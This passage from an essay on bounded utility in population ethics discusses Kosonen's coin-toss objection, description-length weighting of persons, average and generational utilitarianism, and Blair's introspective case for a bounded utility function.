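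The formula adds everything together before applying the bound, and this order matters. Someone in the same discussion imagined two buttons, one that cures 1,000,001 people of terminal cancer and one that cures 1,000,000 and pays a dollar. If lives had a separate bound and the dollar counted on its own, the dollar would outweigh an extra life once the number of lives was large enough. Because the formula adds the dollar to the lives first, the extra life always outweighs the dollar.

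This protects only choices between certain outcomes. Kosonen describes a fair coin toss that brings many unhappy lives on heads and a lollipop for one person on tails. Under the formula, an agent facing 10^30 days of complete misery on heads would accept 10^40 days instead to add a second lollipop on tails. Kosonen finds this ethically untenable, and it is hard to disagree. A defender can't reply that the sufferer has got used to the misery when it is spread over more and more people.

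The commenter who proposed the formula also suggested keeping the plain sum but giving people unequal weights, which shrink exponentially as the description needed to pick out a person and a time gets longer. "Me, now" is short and "my wife, an hour from now" is slightly longer, but most of 3↑↑↑3 people have no short description and would get weights of around 1 in 3↑↑↑3. If the weights add up to a finite number, total utility is bounded. This version is compatible with ex ante Pareto, because Harsanyi's theorem allows unequal weights, but it is not impartial. Another commenter asked why the speaker's wife should get much more weight than the girl in the next seat on a bus. A person who happened to be number 3↑↑↑3 in some list would also count for far more than her neighbours, because her number is easy to state.

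Finally, one can deny that the goodness of a world is a sum. Tarsney and Thomas (2022) classify total utilitarianism as additive and average utilitarianism as non-additive in *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds*. On additive views, large changes in population size generally matter a great deal. If each life has bounded utility, the average is bounded too, and Kosonen notes that the average view then needs no bending function and avoids the conflict with ex ante Pareto.

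But on the average view, ten good lives and 3↑↑↑3 equally good lives are equally valuable, so no reduction in the probability of success would be worth accepting for the larger number. The view can also imply that adding a miserable person is better than adding happy ones. If ten people have a welfare of 100 each, adding one person at −10 lowers the average to 90, while adding ten people at 50 lowers it to 75.

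The philosopher Kalle Grill has defended adding up the average welfare of each generation, partly to escape the objection about the ancient Egyptians. Tarsney, Geruso and Spears reply in *Egyptians, Aliens, and Okies* that the value of adding a life would still depend on other lives that seem irrelevant. Grill's view doesn't provide a bound either, unless the number of generations is limited.

### Imagining a better world

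These objections assume that an additional good life is always worth as much as the one before. In *Uncommon Utilitarianism #3* (LessWrong, 27 October 2025), Blair rejects that assumption based on introspection. When Blair tries to imagine an ideal world, each change seems to bring it closer to an optimum, whether the change adds happy people or makes one person happier. If Blair's utility were unbounded, there should always be another change that made the world substantially better. An agent that cared only about the number of paper clips would always find such a change, since it could add more paper clips. Blair allows that other people's values may work this way too.

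One reader found this more persuasive than the essay's mathematical arguments, because a defender of a bound needs some reason, beyond the wish to avoid muggers, why further happy lives should add less utility. But the same reader wondered whether the feeling of levelling off might come from the hedonic treadmill, people's tendency to get used to improvements and return to their usual level of happiness. If so, the feeling might reflect a limit of human psychology rather than of value. The reader especially doubted that bad outcomes level off.

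Another commenter objected that setting a bound at any practical number looks like scope insensitivity, the failure to respond to differences in scale. Blair answered that the bound is far above, but not wildly above, any future Blair hopes for.

Introspection seems to be a better guide to the value of extra years in one's own life than to the value of extra lives. Someone who imagines a perfect world pictures it from one place at a time, so adding another happy planet beyond the horizon doesn't change the picture. The improvement therefore feels small to her, though it would not feel small to the people on that planet. When she imagines her own life getting longer, she takes the viewpoint of the only person who will live those years, so if they seem to matter less to her, nobody else is in a position to disagree.
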